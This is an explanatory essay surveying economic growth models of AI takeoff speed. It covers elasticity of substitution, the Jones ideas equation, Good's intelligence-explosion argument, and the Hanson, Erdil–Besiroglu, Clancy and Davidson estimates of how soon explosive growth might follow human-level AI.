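# How long after human-level AI would explosive growth come? What economic models say about takeoff speed

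## What the interval is and how growth models measure it

Takeoff speed is the pace at which the world changes once AI reaches roughly human ability. Economists and forecasters study part of this by asking how long the interval would be between human-level AI and explosive growth. Human-level AI means AI that can do essentially every task a human worker can do, at no greater cost. Explosive growth means world output growing about ten times faster than today's rate of about 3% a year, so the usual threshold is 30%.

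Estimates of the interval range from about a year to many decades. Toward the fast end, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years the simulation reaches a singularity, a point in finite time at which a model's output or technology becomes infinite and the model stops applying. Toward the slow end, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) projects the historical pattern of automation forward and finds growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. In its extreme case, where AI makes the whole economy grow like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. One reason for caution, which *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out, is that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150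 years, through both electrification and the computer. Jones nevertheless thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise the rate.

The figures of six years and several decades are estimates of different intervals. Davidson and colleagues count from a sudden jump in automation that they impose on the model. Jones and Tonetti count from today's economy and let automation spread gradually, so their dates include the time AI takes to become capable as well as whatever comes after.

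### Several meanings of takeoff

The word "takeoff" covers both the rise in AI's abilities (capability takeoff) and the resulting rise in output (economic takeoff). In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in something close to the first sense, for the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes Bostrom's scale, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) starts earlier, measuring from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them.

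| Count starts at | Count stops at | What it tracks | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Superintelligence | AI's abilities | Bostrom |
| AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to do 100% | AI's abilities | Davidson's report |
| A sudden step of automation | Singularity | Technology and output | Davidson and colleagues |
| Today's economy | Infinite income | Output | Jones and Tonetti |
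| First four-year doubling of output | First one-year doubling | Output | Christiano |
| Human-level AI | Growth of 30% a year | Output | The interval, as used here |

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. An economy doubles in about 35 years at 2% annual growth, in about 2.6 years at 30%, and in one year at 100%. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano used doublings to give "slow takeoff" a testable definition. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first single year in which it doubles. It is fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. Even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, roughly six times today's rate.

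Christiano expects a slow takeoff, though Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast one at about a third. History offers few precedents for a fast takeoff. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for cases where output doubled in some number of years without having already doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

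The test can also count a takeoff as fast when AI output grows smoothly. A worked example in *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, simply adds AI output to human output. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI output triples annually. Total output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 100 units to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced about 1 unit and the total was about 101, so with a little growth in human output, the total has just doubled over those four years. The takeoff therefore counts as slow. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 50 units to 200. Total output rose by only about half over the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew by a constant factor every year.

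Such differences of definition explain some of the disagreement about AI's future, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mainly drafted under human direction. The report separates technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as targets of a forecast. It cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires deployment. The dates may be outdated because AI has advanced a long way since then, but the 69-year gap shows how much the choice of target can matter, even between milestones that sound nearly alike. The report adds that people who share a definition, an employer and a set of data still reach very different conclusions.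 Explaining those remaining differences requires examining the models themselves.

### Production, tasks and substitution

Growth models start from a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. In the simplest version, output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labor L (people's work), written Y = F(K, L). *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) makes the usual assumption that doubling both inputs doubles output. Productivity is how much output a given quantity of inputs yields. Better technology raises it, and economists often write the level of technology as A.

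When one input becomes plentiful and another does not, the effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For someone making pancakes with only two eggs, extra flour adds almost nothing, because the elasticity between flour and eggs is close to zero. Brown eggs and white eggs replace each other freely, so the elasticity between them is very high.

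The value one is a dividing line. Take an economy that starts with equal amounts of machines and labor, gives them equal weight, and then acquires a hundred times as many machines with no extra workers. In the standard formula, where Y is proportional to (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ) and the elasticity equals 1/(1−ρ), the results are:

- With an elasticity of one half, output roughly doubles, and no further quantity of machines can push it past double.
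- With an elasticity of one, output rises tenfold.
- With an elasticity of two, output rises about thirtyfold, and machines alone can keep it growing.

In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor today is no greater than one. Workers are therefore the scarce input, and adding machines cannot sustain growth unless technology also makes each worker more effective. For them, the central question about AI is whether and when it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth by itself.

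Machines have replaced people completely in some kinds of work and hardly at all in others, which a single number for "capital versus labor" can't capture. Task models therefore split production into many tasks. In the version that Jones and Tonetti use, either a machine or a person can do any given task, and firms switch to machines once a dollar of machinery gets more of it done than a dollar of wages. Grain threshing, for example, passed from farm hands to the combine harvester. People and machines are thus perfect substitutes within a task, but the elasticity of substitution across tasks is below one, because every task is necessary and more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. In Jones and Tonetti's extreme case, where the output of every task but one is infinite, total output equals the output of the remaining task. A necessary task that lags behind the others like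 this is called a weak link.

People may also keep doing a task after a machine could do it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost, and notes that slow adoption or regulation may still keep people in the job. Output depends on the tasks firms have actually automated, which may be fewer than the automatable tasks that define human-level AI.

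### The ideas equation

So far technology has been a given. To ask whether AI could speed up technological progress itself, a model needs an account of where technology comes from, and most of the work on takeoff borrows one that Charles Jones, the economist already quoted, published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the amount by which technology A rises per unit of time. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) sets how productive each of them is. The other two symbols carry most of the later argument. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains them by their customary nicknames:

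- **λ (lambda), the "stepping-on-toes" effect.** Twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. A λ of one would mean no such loss; a λ of 0.5 means that doubling the researchers raises the pace by about 41%.
- **β (beta), the "fishing-out" effect.** People find the easy ideas first, so each further proportional improvement takes more work than the last. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

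Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). If L stays fixed, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate falls because A^(−β) shrinks as A rises. With β equal to one, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

Technology has not faded in this way over the past two centuries. Jones's explanation was that L grew, because better technology supported a larger population, which supplied more researchers. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into growth at (λ/β) × n, the rate at which the extra researchers just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r. It is the percentage rise in technology that a 1% rise in cumulative research effort brings in the long run. Trammell and Korinek reason that the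 same history is evidence that β is above zero. The number of researchers has grown for a very long time, while the growth rate of technology has stayed flat or drifted down. If ideas were not getting harder to find, the additional researchers should have made growth speed up.

AI changes the equation by changing what L is. Suppose AI can do research as well as a person, and let A measure how efficiently software uses computing power. Then doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research labor becomes L = C × A, where C is the stock of computing power, and it rises automatically with every improvement in A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

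dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Hold C fixed, so that no new chips arrive. The growth rate now rises with A whenever λ exceeds β, which is to say whenever r is greater than one. Each improvement adds more research labor than the rising difficulty of research uses up.

The table below works through illustrative values, not estimates, on the assumption that the first doubling of A takes one year.

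| Regime | Example | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading (r below 1) | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 | 19% longer than the last | About 25 years |
| Exponential (r = 1) | λ = β | The same time | 10 years |
| Accelerating (r above 1) | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | 16% less time than the last | About 5 years |

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding up feedback loops. Existing technology affects the search for new technology both directly, with a strength of 1−β, and through more capable AI, with a strength of λ in this simple case. If the two strengths sum to more than one, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs. Ord calls this sum, 1+λ−β, r. It is a different number from the r used here, but both cross one at the same point. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that the strengths stay constant, and they stress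 that a loop strong enough for acceleration today may weaken later, when some other input runs short.

The interval can be long even when r exceeds one. If λ exceeds β by only 0.01 in the example above, the doublings shorten so gradually that the singularity is about 145 years away. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short account in World Commerce Review of the model by Davidson and colleagues, also warns that explosive dynamics close to the threshold may take many decades to show up in output. For the interval to be short, r must be well above one, or progress must already be very fast when AI takes over the research.

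Ord observes that when A stands for efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but their ability stays the same. AI could also use its research time to make itself more intelligent, and would presumably do so where that was more productive, so Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound. However, the substitution L = C × A assumes that AI labor alone can advance research. If experiments need computing power that better software cannot replace, the feedback loop is weaker than λ implies.

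### Good's argument and its missing condition

In 1965, long before these models, the mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea that AI would improve itself at an increasing pace. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

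The premises support a sequence of better and better machines, but they don't establish how much better each one is or how long it takes to build. In the fading row of the table, AI does all the research and every generation improves on its predecessor, yet each doubling takes longer than the last. An explosion also requires the gain in research ability from each improvement to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good directly, and add that a shortage of some other necessary input could break the loop even where returns are high.

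Their evidence shows that the extra premise is hard to satisfy. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1% rise in the stock of ideas, with the number of researchers held constant, has raised the rate of discovery by much less than 1%. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that the loop is too weak when human researchers are the only labor. Someone defending Good could answer that these measurements come from a world without ultraintelligent machines, and that a researcher far better than any human may not follow the pattern. That is possible, and Ord's lower-bound point gives it some support. But it is a claim about the size of λ relative to β, or about their equivalents in a richer model, and it needs evidence beyond the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

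### Why infinity appears in the models

An accelerating model reaches infinity in finite time because each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant proportion. In a simple case from Trammell and Korinek, technology doubles in the first period, doubles again in half a period, then in a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into two periods, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects output to become infinite. He compares the singularity, the point where modeled output does so, to singularities in physics, which mark where a model must break down and something it left out must take over. Exponential models have a milder form of the same weakness, since they often fit the early part of an S-shaped curve well and then fail as growth nears a limit. An accelerating curve may fit for only a few years and still describe a very large rise in AI's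 abilities over those years. Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating forever without a singularity.

A model has therefore certainly stopped working by the date of its singularity, and explosive growth would come earlier. If output itself followed Trammell and Korinek's pattern, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, growth would reach 30% a year about five years before the singularity. If doubling times shortened more gradually, as in the accelerating row of the table, growth would reach that rate about 17 years before.

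## The view that replacing human labor is enough for explosive growth

Several economists hold that growth stays at a few percent a year because the supply of workers can't be increased as quickly as the supply of equipment. A firm can double its number of trucks within months, but a country needs decades to double its workforce. AI able to replace workers would remove this limit, because factories could produce machine workers the way they produce trucks. Growth could then speed up greatly even if AI made no discoveries.

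### People, ideas and the long-run record

World output grew far more slowly in the past than it does now. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) uses estimates in which growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. In 2020 Davidson's colleague David Roodman found that a simple curve, on which growth speeds up as output rises, fits the estimates back to 10,000 BC. The curve reaches infinite output by 2047 if it is extended forward.

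In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that growth accelerated through most of history because extra output fed more people, whose ideas raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as output rose, and from about 1900 growth in income per person in the leading economies stopped accelerating. Davidson argues that AI workers would restore the loop, because more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output.

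Kremer's loop explains why growth accelerated and then held steady in the twentieth century, whereas Roodman's curve alone doesn't explain why it stopped accelerating. The ancient figures are rough, though. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, favor this reading of history but accept that the data are open to reasonable debate. They report that Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. Davidson also thinks stagnation is quite plausible, because slowing population growth slows growth in the number of researchers.

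The Industrial Revolution may be a closer precedent for replacing a scarce input. From 1750, population, wages and the stock of machinery all rose quickly. Farmland rents stayed nearly flat, though this growth should have made land scarcer and raised rents sharply. The online essay *Explosive growth from substitution* attributes this to coal and steam, which took over work that had depended on land. Even so, growth afterward settled at a few percent a year, with labor as the scarce input.

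### Hanson's eras and Hanson's model

The economist Robin Hanson sees a series of steps in the same record that Roodman fits with a smooth curve. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so each transition multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson predicts that another such step would leave the economy doubling every week to every month, though dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from trend.

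Two past transitions are weak evidence for a forecast. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) reported an earlier version of the projection, in which the median date for the economy to start doubling every one or two years was around 2025. That date has passed without the change.

The 2001 paper also contains a growth model that makes no use of historical eras. Output depends on labor, computers and other capital. General technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. While computers only assist people, they have a weight of 2% in production, and output grows 4.3% a year. Once they are cheap enough to do the workers' jobs too, their weight rises to 27%, and growth becomes

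g = (a + γp) / (1 − β − γ) = (1% + 0.27 × 35%) / 0.23 ≈ 45%

Here a is the improvement in general technology, p is the rate at which computer prices fall, γ is the weight of computers, and β is the weight of other capital (0.5). The economy then doubles every 18 months. If people keep a fifth of labor's former role, perhaps because customers want a human, it doubles every 27 months. Raising all the weights by a fifth brings the doubling time below six months.

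Hanson called these estimates conservative, and the model assumes diminishing returns even when all inputs increase together. But almost all of the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If that price stopped falling (p = 0), the formula would again give 4.3% growth, even with machines doing all the work.

### How fast machine workers can multiply

A simpler calculation assumes that doubling every input doubles output, and it holds both technology and prices fixed. The capital stock then grows at the rate

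growth = s(Y/K) − δ

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, Y/K is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year. With saving of 25%, Y/K of one third and depreciation of 5%, growth is 3.3%. In an ordinary economy even that can't last on investment alone, because workers are scarce and Y/K falls as machines accumulate.

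If capital can replace workers as well as tools, output per unit of capital (Y/K) doesn't fall. In Trammell and Korinek's version, Y/K becomes the number of machines one machine can build in a year. The table shows how much depends on this number.

| Kind of capital | Yearly output per dollar of cost | Depreciation | Growth at 25% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's mix | $0.33 | 5% | 3.3% |
| Machine worker, expensive | $0.40 | 10% | 0% |
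| Machine worker, at the threshold | $1.60 | 10% | 30% |
| Machine worker, cheap | $2.00 | 10% | 40% |

The cost of a machine worker therefore determines whether growth is explosive. If a worker produces output worth twice its cost each year, growth is 40%, but if the same worker is five times as expensive, there is no growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cost, allowing for the buildings and tools that machine workers would need. In their model, growth exceeds 30% if a machine worker costs less than about $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. This threshold is $15,000 at a saving rate of 20% and about $21,000 at 25%. They estimate that a machine worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a best guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. The brain may well need ten times as many, in which case a machine worker would cost $150,000 at 2023 chip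 prices, too much for explosive growth. AI may also need more or less computing than a brain.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an online essay, replaces the single figure for Y/K with US government data on what 398 industries buy from one another and how much equipment each uses. If labor were free and the economy reinvested everything, output could double in 1.1 years with factories running their current hours. Including the cost of robots at $30,000 each, and of servers that each do the thinking of over a hundred workers, raises the doubling time to 1.2 years, and costs ten times higher raise it to 2.1 years. Once machine workers are cheap, ordinary equipment limits growth, and making the machine workers even cheaper speeds it up very little.

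Those figures leave out consumption. With a plausible amount of consumption, more expensive mining and energy, and some construction delays, the essay's growth rates are about 26% a year at current factory hours, which is below the 30% threshold, and 38% with round-the-clock operation, which is above it. These rates also assume an economy that has already been rebuilt for growth, with machinery making up 17% of output instead of 1%. The essay estimates that this rebuilding would take several years.

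### Automating production, research or both

All these calculations assume that machines take over production while people still do the research. In a 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while workers' share of income would fall toward zero. If the machines also improved, growth would keep rising. For example, if the yield of the cheap machine worker in the table increased by 10% a year, growth would rise from 40% in the first year to 45% in the second and about 50% in the third.

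Land and other natural resources weaken the result but do not overturn it. Their owners receive less than 5% of income today. If their share were fixed at 5%, automation would raise capital's share from 33% to 95% and increase long-run growth about thirteenfold, from 2% to roughly 27%.

Automating research alone does less in the long run. For the US economy as a whole, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the returns to research, r, are about one third, far below the threshold of one. On that estimate, automated research would raise long-run technology growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate. There could still be a burst of progress first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that software as efficient as the brain would let the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. Faster research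 could also bring forward the automation of production.

The two kinds of automation are much stronger together. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth can reach a singularity even when tasks remain only moderately good substitutes for one another, as long as capital has a large enough role in both production and research. The economic and technological feedback loops then reinforce each other. Erdil and Besiroglu express the condition for accelerating growth as

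r + d > 1

where d is the percentage rise in output from 1% more of every input that investment can multiply. When people must do the production work, r has to exceed one by itself. When machines do both, an r of 0.32 is enough provided d exceeds 0.68, and Erdil and Besiroglu judge that labor and capital together are well above that today. Research too weak to start an explosion could therefore still accelerate one that automated production had begun.

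### From growth rates to an interval

AI can count as human-level while costing as much as a person, which is too expensive for 30% growth. At that cost, a machine worker would earn an ordinary return, say 15% of its price a year to cover depreciation and interest. Growth of 30% requires a return of 160%, as the table above shows, so the price must fall about elevenfold. If it halved every 2.5 years, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume for computing hardware, that would take between eight and nine years. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the computing needed for a given AI ability also halves each year, and the two trends together would cut the wait to about two and a half years. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* is more optimistic still, arguing that AI that initially cost as much as a person would cost a fraction of that within a year.

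The machine workforce also has to become large. If it starts at 1% of the size of the human workforce and grows 40% a year, it will match the human workforce in about 14 years. Computing capacity has grown much faster than that. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. If the machine workforce grew at that rate, it would match the human one in about four years. A newer Epoch AI figure, for the computing power of chips sold each quarter, is a 2.5-fold rise each year since 2024. At that rate, it would take five years.

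Matching the human workforce is a different milestone from explosive growth. The last column below assumes that each machine worker adds as much output as a person and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of machine workforce | Matches human workforce | Total output growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 14 years | About 18 years |
| 2.5-fold | About 5 years | About 3.5 years |
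| 3.3-fold | About 4 years | Just over 2 years |

If the number of machine workers grows 40% a year, they must outnumber people nearly three to one before the combined workforce grows 30% a year. One machine worker for every seven people is enough if their number grows 3.3-fold a year.

The faster rows are hard to sustain. Chip output has grown quickly because investors have moved money into it from the rest of the economy, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year already. If chip prices halve every 2.5 years, spending has to grow about 2.5-fold a year for computing to grow 3.3-fold. After four years, spending would reach nearly $40 trillion a year, which is about a third of today's world output and more than the world would save if it saved 25% of its output.

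Outside investment can still shorten the slow case considerably. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an automated sector that reinvests its own output while the existing economy adds a fixed amount each year. Applied to machine workers that yield twice their cost and increase in number by 40% a year, the model predicts that the sector would grow from nothing to the size of the existing economy in about nine years if that economy contributes 1% of its output annually, or about five years if it contributes 5%.

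Better software could shorten the time further by letting each chip do more work. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that quality-adjusted US AI output grew by over 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity grew by over 200%. At 2,000% a year, output would rise a hundredfold in about 18 months. But the quality adjustment measures gains on work that AI could already do, and machine workers also need buildings, tools and, for physical jobs, bodies.

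### Regulation, scarce resources and human-made goods

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation would block explosive growth. Limits on AI would have to hold across much of the world for decades, despite enormous gains from breaking them and the falling costs of training AI. They cite Britain, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out both, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s. But those bans were meant to stop technology from crossing borders, while most rules on AI would restrict its use at home. Governments have been better at slowing the domestic use of a technology, as they did with nuclear power. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, and a ten-year delay would be longer than most of the intervals calculated above.

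They reach the same conclusion about scarce natural resources. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and cities and other built-up land cover only 1.5% of habitable land. Even with no gains in efficiency, that leaves room for output to rise about a hundredfold, which would take about 17 years at 30% annual growth. This is a good answer to the claim that resources would stop explosive growth from starting, but it leaves open how quickly people could build the mines and power plants needed.

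The objection that people may prefer human-made goods is harder to dismiss. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that it may not take seriously an AI that can flexibly replace people, but someone who wants a human priest or a live concert may not care how capable the AI is. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build machines without limit while consumer goods still need some human labor. If capital's share in making those goods is one third, a capital stock growing by 40% a year raises consumption by only about 13% a year. The objection's strength therefore depends on how much people would spend on human work once everything else was cheap, and today's spending is a poor guide to that.

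After weighing all the objections, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against high confidence in this estimate, partly because it relies on using growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### Clancy's counter-case

The economist Matt Clancy argued against Besiroglu's view in *The Great Inflection?*, published in Asterisk magazine in June 2023. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, sustained for a decade or more. Assuming AI could do most or all human tasks, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20% and Besiroglu put it at 65%.

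Clancy's main evidence is that people have been automating work for a long time without growth accelerating. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human "computers", and in principle firms could have multiplied those machines as fast as they liked. Clancy explains the steady growth with a model from Aghion, Jones and Jones in which inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them necessary. Automating 1% of the tasks each year frees 1% of the workers to help with the rest. If each task also gets 1% harder every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays constant. In this model, growth accelerates only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

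Besiroglu agreed with that last point and expects AI to meet it. Earlier machines each took over a narrow piece of work and often required firms to reorganize around them, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. Explosive growth may not require full automation. In a calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu, cheap automation of 90% of tasks raises output up to a hundredfold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. If that increase took 17 years, growth would average about 30% a year. This assumes practically unlimited machine labor on the automated tasks, but in 2023 all the world's chips could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most.

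Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to hold automation back. Crops take time to grow, and clinical trials take time to run. Many jobs have no written record for an AI to learn from, so it might have to learn them as slowly as an apprentice does. Doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licenses. Besiroglu replied to several of these individually, suggesting for instance that AI could run many experiments in parallel or replace some with simulations. Clancy answered that no single bottleneck has to be decisive, because different ones will hold back different industries. Industries that escape them all may progress explosively and still add little to economic growth, since their products become cheap and shrink as a share of spending.

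The evidence from past automation is much weaker if AI can do every task at no greater cost than a person, because no earlier technology came close to that. The argument from bottlenecks is weakened less. Changing a licensing law or collecting the data can take years, and the calculations that give intervals of two to five years assume that each new machine worker starts producing as soon as it exists. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu called any probability between 25% and 75% reasonable. Clancy also expects advanced AI to raise growth, but doubted that economic models could predict by how much.

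## The view that the acceleration starts before human-level AI

The calculations above measure time from human-level AI and assume ordinary growth before it. Other forecasters think the acceleration starts earlier. They argue that AI able to do only part of human work already speeds up the research that produces better AI, so much of the transition is over by the time AI reaches human level. The whole transition might take ten years and seem gradual throughout, with only the last year or two coming after human-level AI.

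In the task model of research that Clancy used, people move to the remaining tasks as machines take over the others. If AI does a share f of the tasks at negligible cost, each remaining task gets 1/(1−f) times as much labor, which has the same effect as multiplying all research labor by that factor. The factor is 1.25 when AI does 20% of the tasks, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%, so the gains start early but most come when few tasks are left.

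### Davidson's compute-centric model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) turns this argument into a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. It estimates how long AI would take to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing 100%, weighted by their economic value in 2020. A task counts once firms would profit from switching to AI and could do so within a year if they gave it priority. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in physical jobs but not the physical work, so the 100% mark falls somewhat short of human-level AI.

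The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training an AI system multiplied by the quality of the software. If better algorithms let a company train an equally capable system with half the computing, its effective compute has doubled. For the largest training run in the world,

effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

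and the growth rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of effective compute. This treats every improvement in algorithms as equivalent to having more chips. It also assumes that some amount of computing would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020.

Davidson's best guess is that the training requirements for 100% AI are 10,000 times those for 20% AI, with anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. One argument for a small gap comes from biology. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and an AI model three times as large takes about ten times as much computing to train. If that difference in size explains why humans can do all human jobs and chimpanzees almost none, a tenfold increase in training requirements might be enough. The argument for a large gap is that machines can be good at some tasks while far from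 able to do others. People have automated perhaps 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, most of them on farms, with methods that come nowhere near automating the rest.

The speed of crossing the gap depends first on human investment. Once AI proves useful, companies spend more on research and devote a larger fraction of the world's chips to the biggest training run. On a simple estimate, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and by 0.4 once that fraction can rise no further. At an average of 0.5 a year, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

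AI then feeds back into its own development. As the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out, three production functions cover ordinary goods, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labor and effective compute, and the results determine how much capital and compute, and how much automation, the next period starts with. Davidson added these elements in stages:

| What the estimate includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
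|---|---|
| Human investment, simple version | 8 |
| Human investment, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also automating research and production | 5 |
| Thousands of possible inputs instead of one best guess | 4 |
| AI research possibly easier to automate than other work | 3 |

Automation therefore cuts the time by more than half. The table gives a rough sketch of how much time is saved at each stage. Suppose that each tenfold rise in effective compute would take two years without automation and lets AI do another 20% of tasks. Suppose also that AI multiplies research labor by 1/(1−f), as in the simple case above. The two right-hand columns use different values of λ, which measures the stepping-on-toes effect.

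| Share of tasks AI can do | No automation | Automation, λ = 1 | Automation, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2 years | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 40% to 60% | 2 years | 1.0 year | 1.4 years |
| 60% to 80% | 2 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 80% to 100% | 2 years | 0.2 years | 0.6 years |
| Total | 8 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |

Automating the last fifth of the tasks takes between ten weeks and seven months, although AI never makes a sudden leap. The sketch favors the argument by assuming that AI speeds up spending on chips as well as research, and that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the others.

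### Davidson's results and what became of the dates

Davidson's report gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years. Takeoff takes less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, apparently from a different run. The report's median rises to 4.3 years if takeoff is counted from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research instead of the whole economy. This median is higher because AI has probably automated much of AI research by the time it can do 20% of other work.

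Davidson's best guess is that getting from there to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would take less than a year. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and AI that could do all the research would raise total research effort more than tenfold. If progress were proportional to effort, ten times the effort would bring ten doublings a year, about a thousandfold gain. With λ at 0.5, it would bring only about three doublings, roughly a ninefold gain, which is small compared with the 10,000-fold gap between 20% and 100% AI. The estimate is therefore more plausible if research effort keeps growing well past tenfold as the software improves.

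All these figures describe capability takeoff. Davidson expected firms to take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, even if AI could do all of them after three years. Workers and companies facing replacement would resist, and people would be cautious about handing over decisions. AI companies can adopt their own systems much faster, so research could accelerate well before most of the economy changed.

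The results also depend heavily on how much computing human-level AI needs. Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms, which gave about a 25% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. With a median of 10^31, a hundred thousand times lower, that chance rose to about 40%, and the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years rose from 50% to 70%. One reason is that the gap between 20% and 100% AI can't be larger than the gap between today's AI and 100% AI, which is smaller when the requirement is lower. The other is that if human-level AI is easy to reach, companies will still be using a small fraction of the world's chips for their largest training run when they reach 20% AI. A company that uses 1% of the chips can get 100 times as much computing by taking over the rest.

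Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suspects that a later arrival of human-level AI might instead mean a faster takeoff. The world would have built up enormous amounts of computing power by then, and a breakthrough could use all of it at once.

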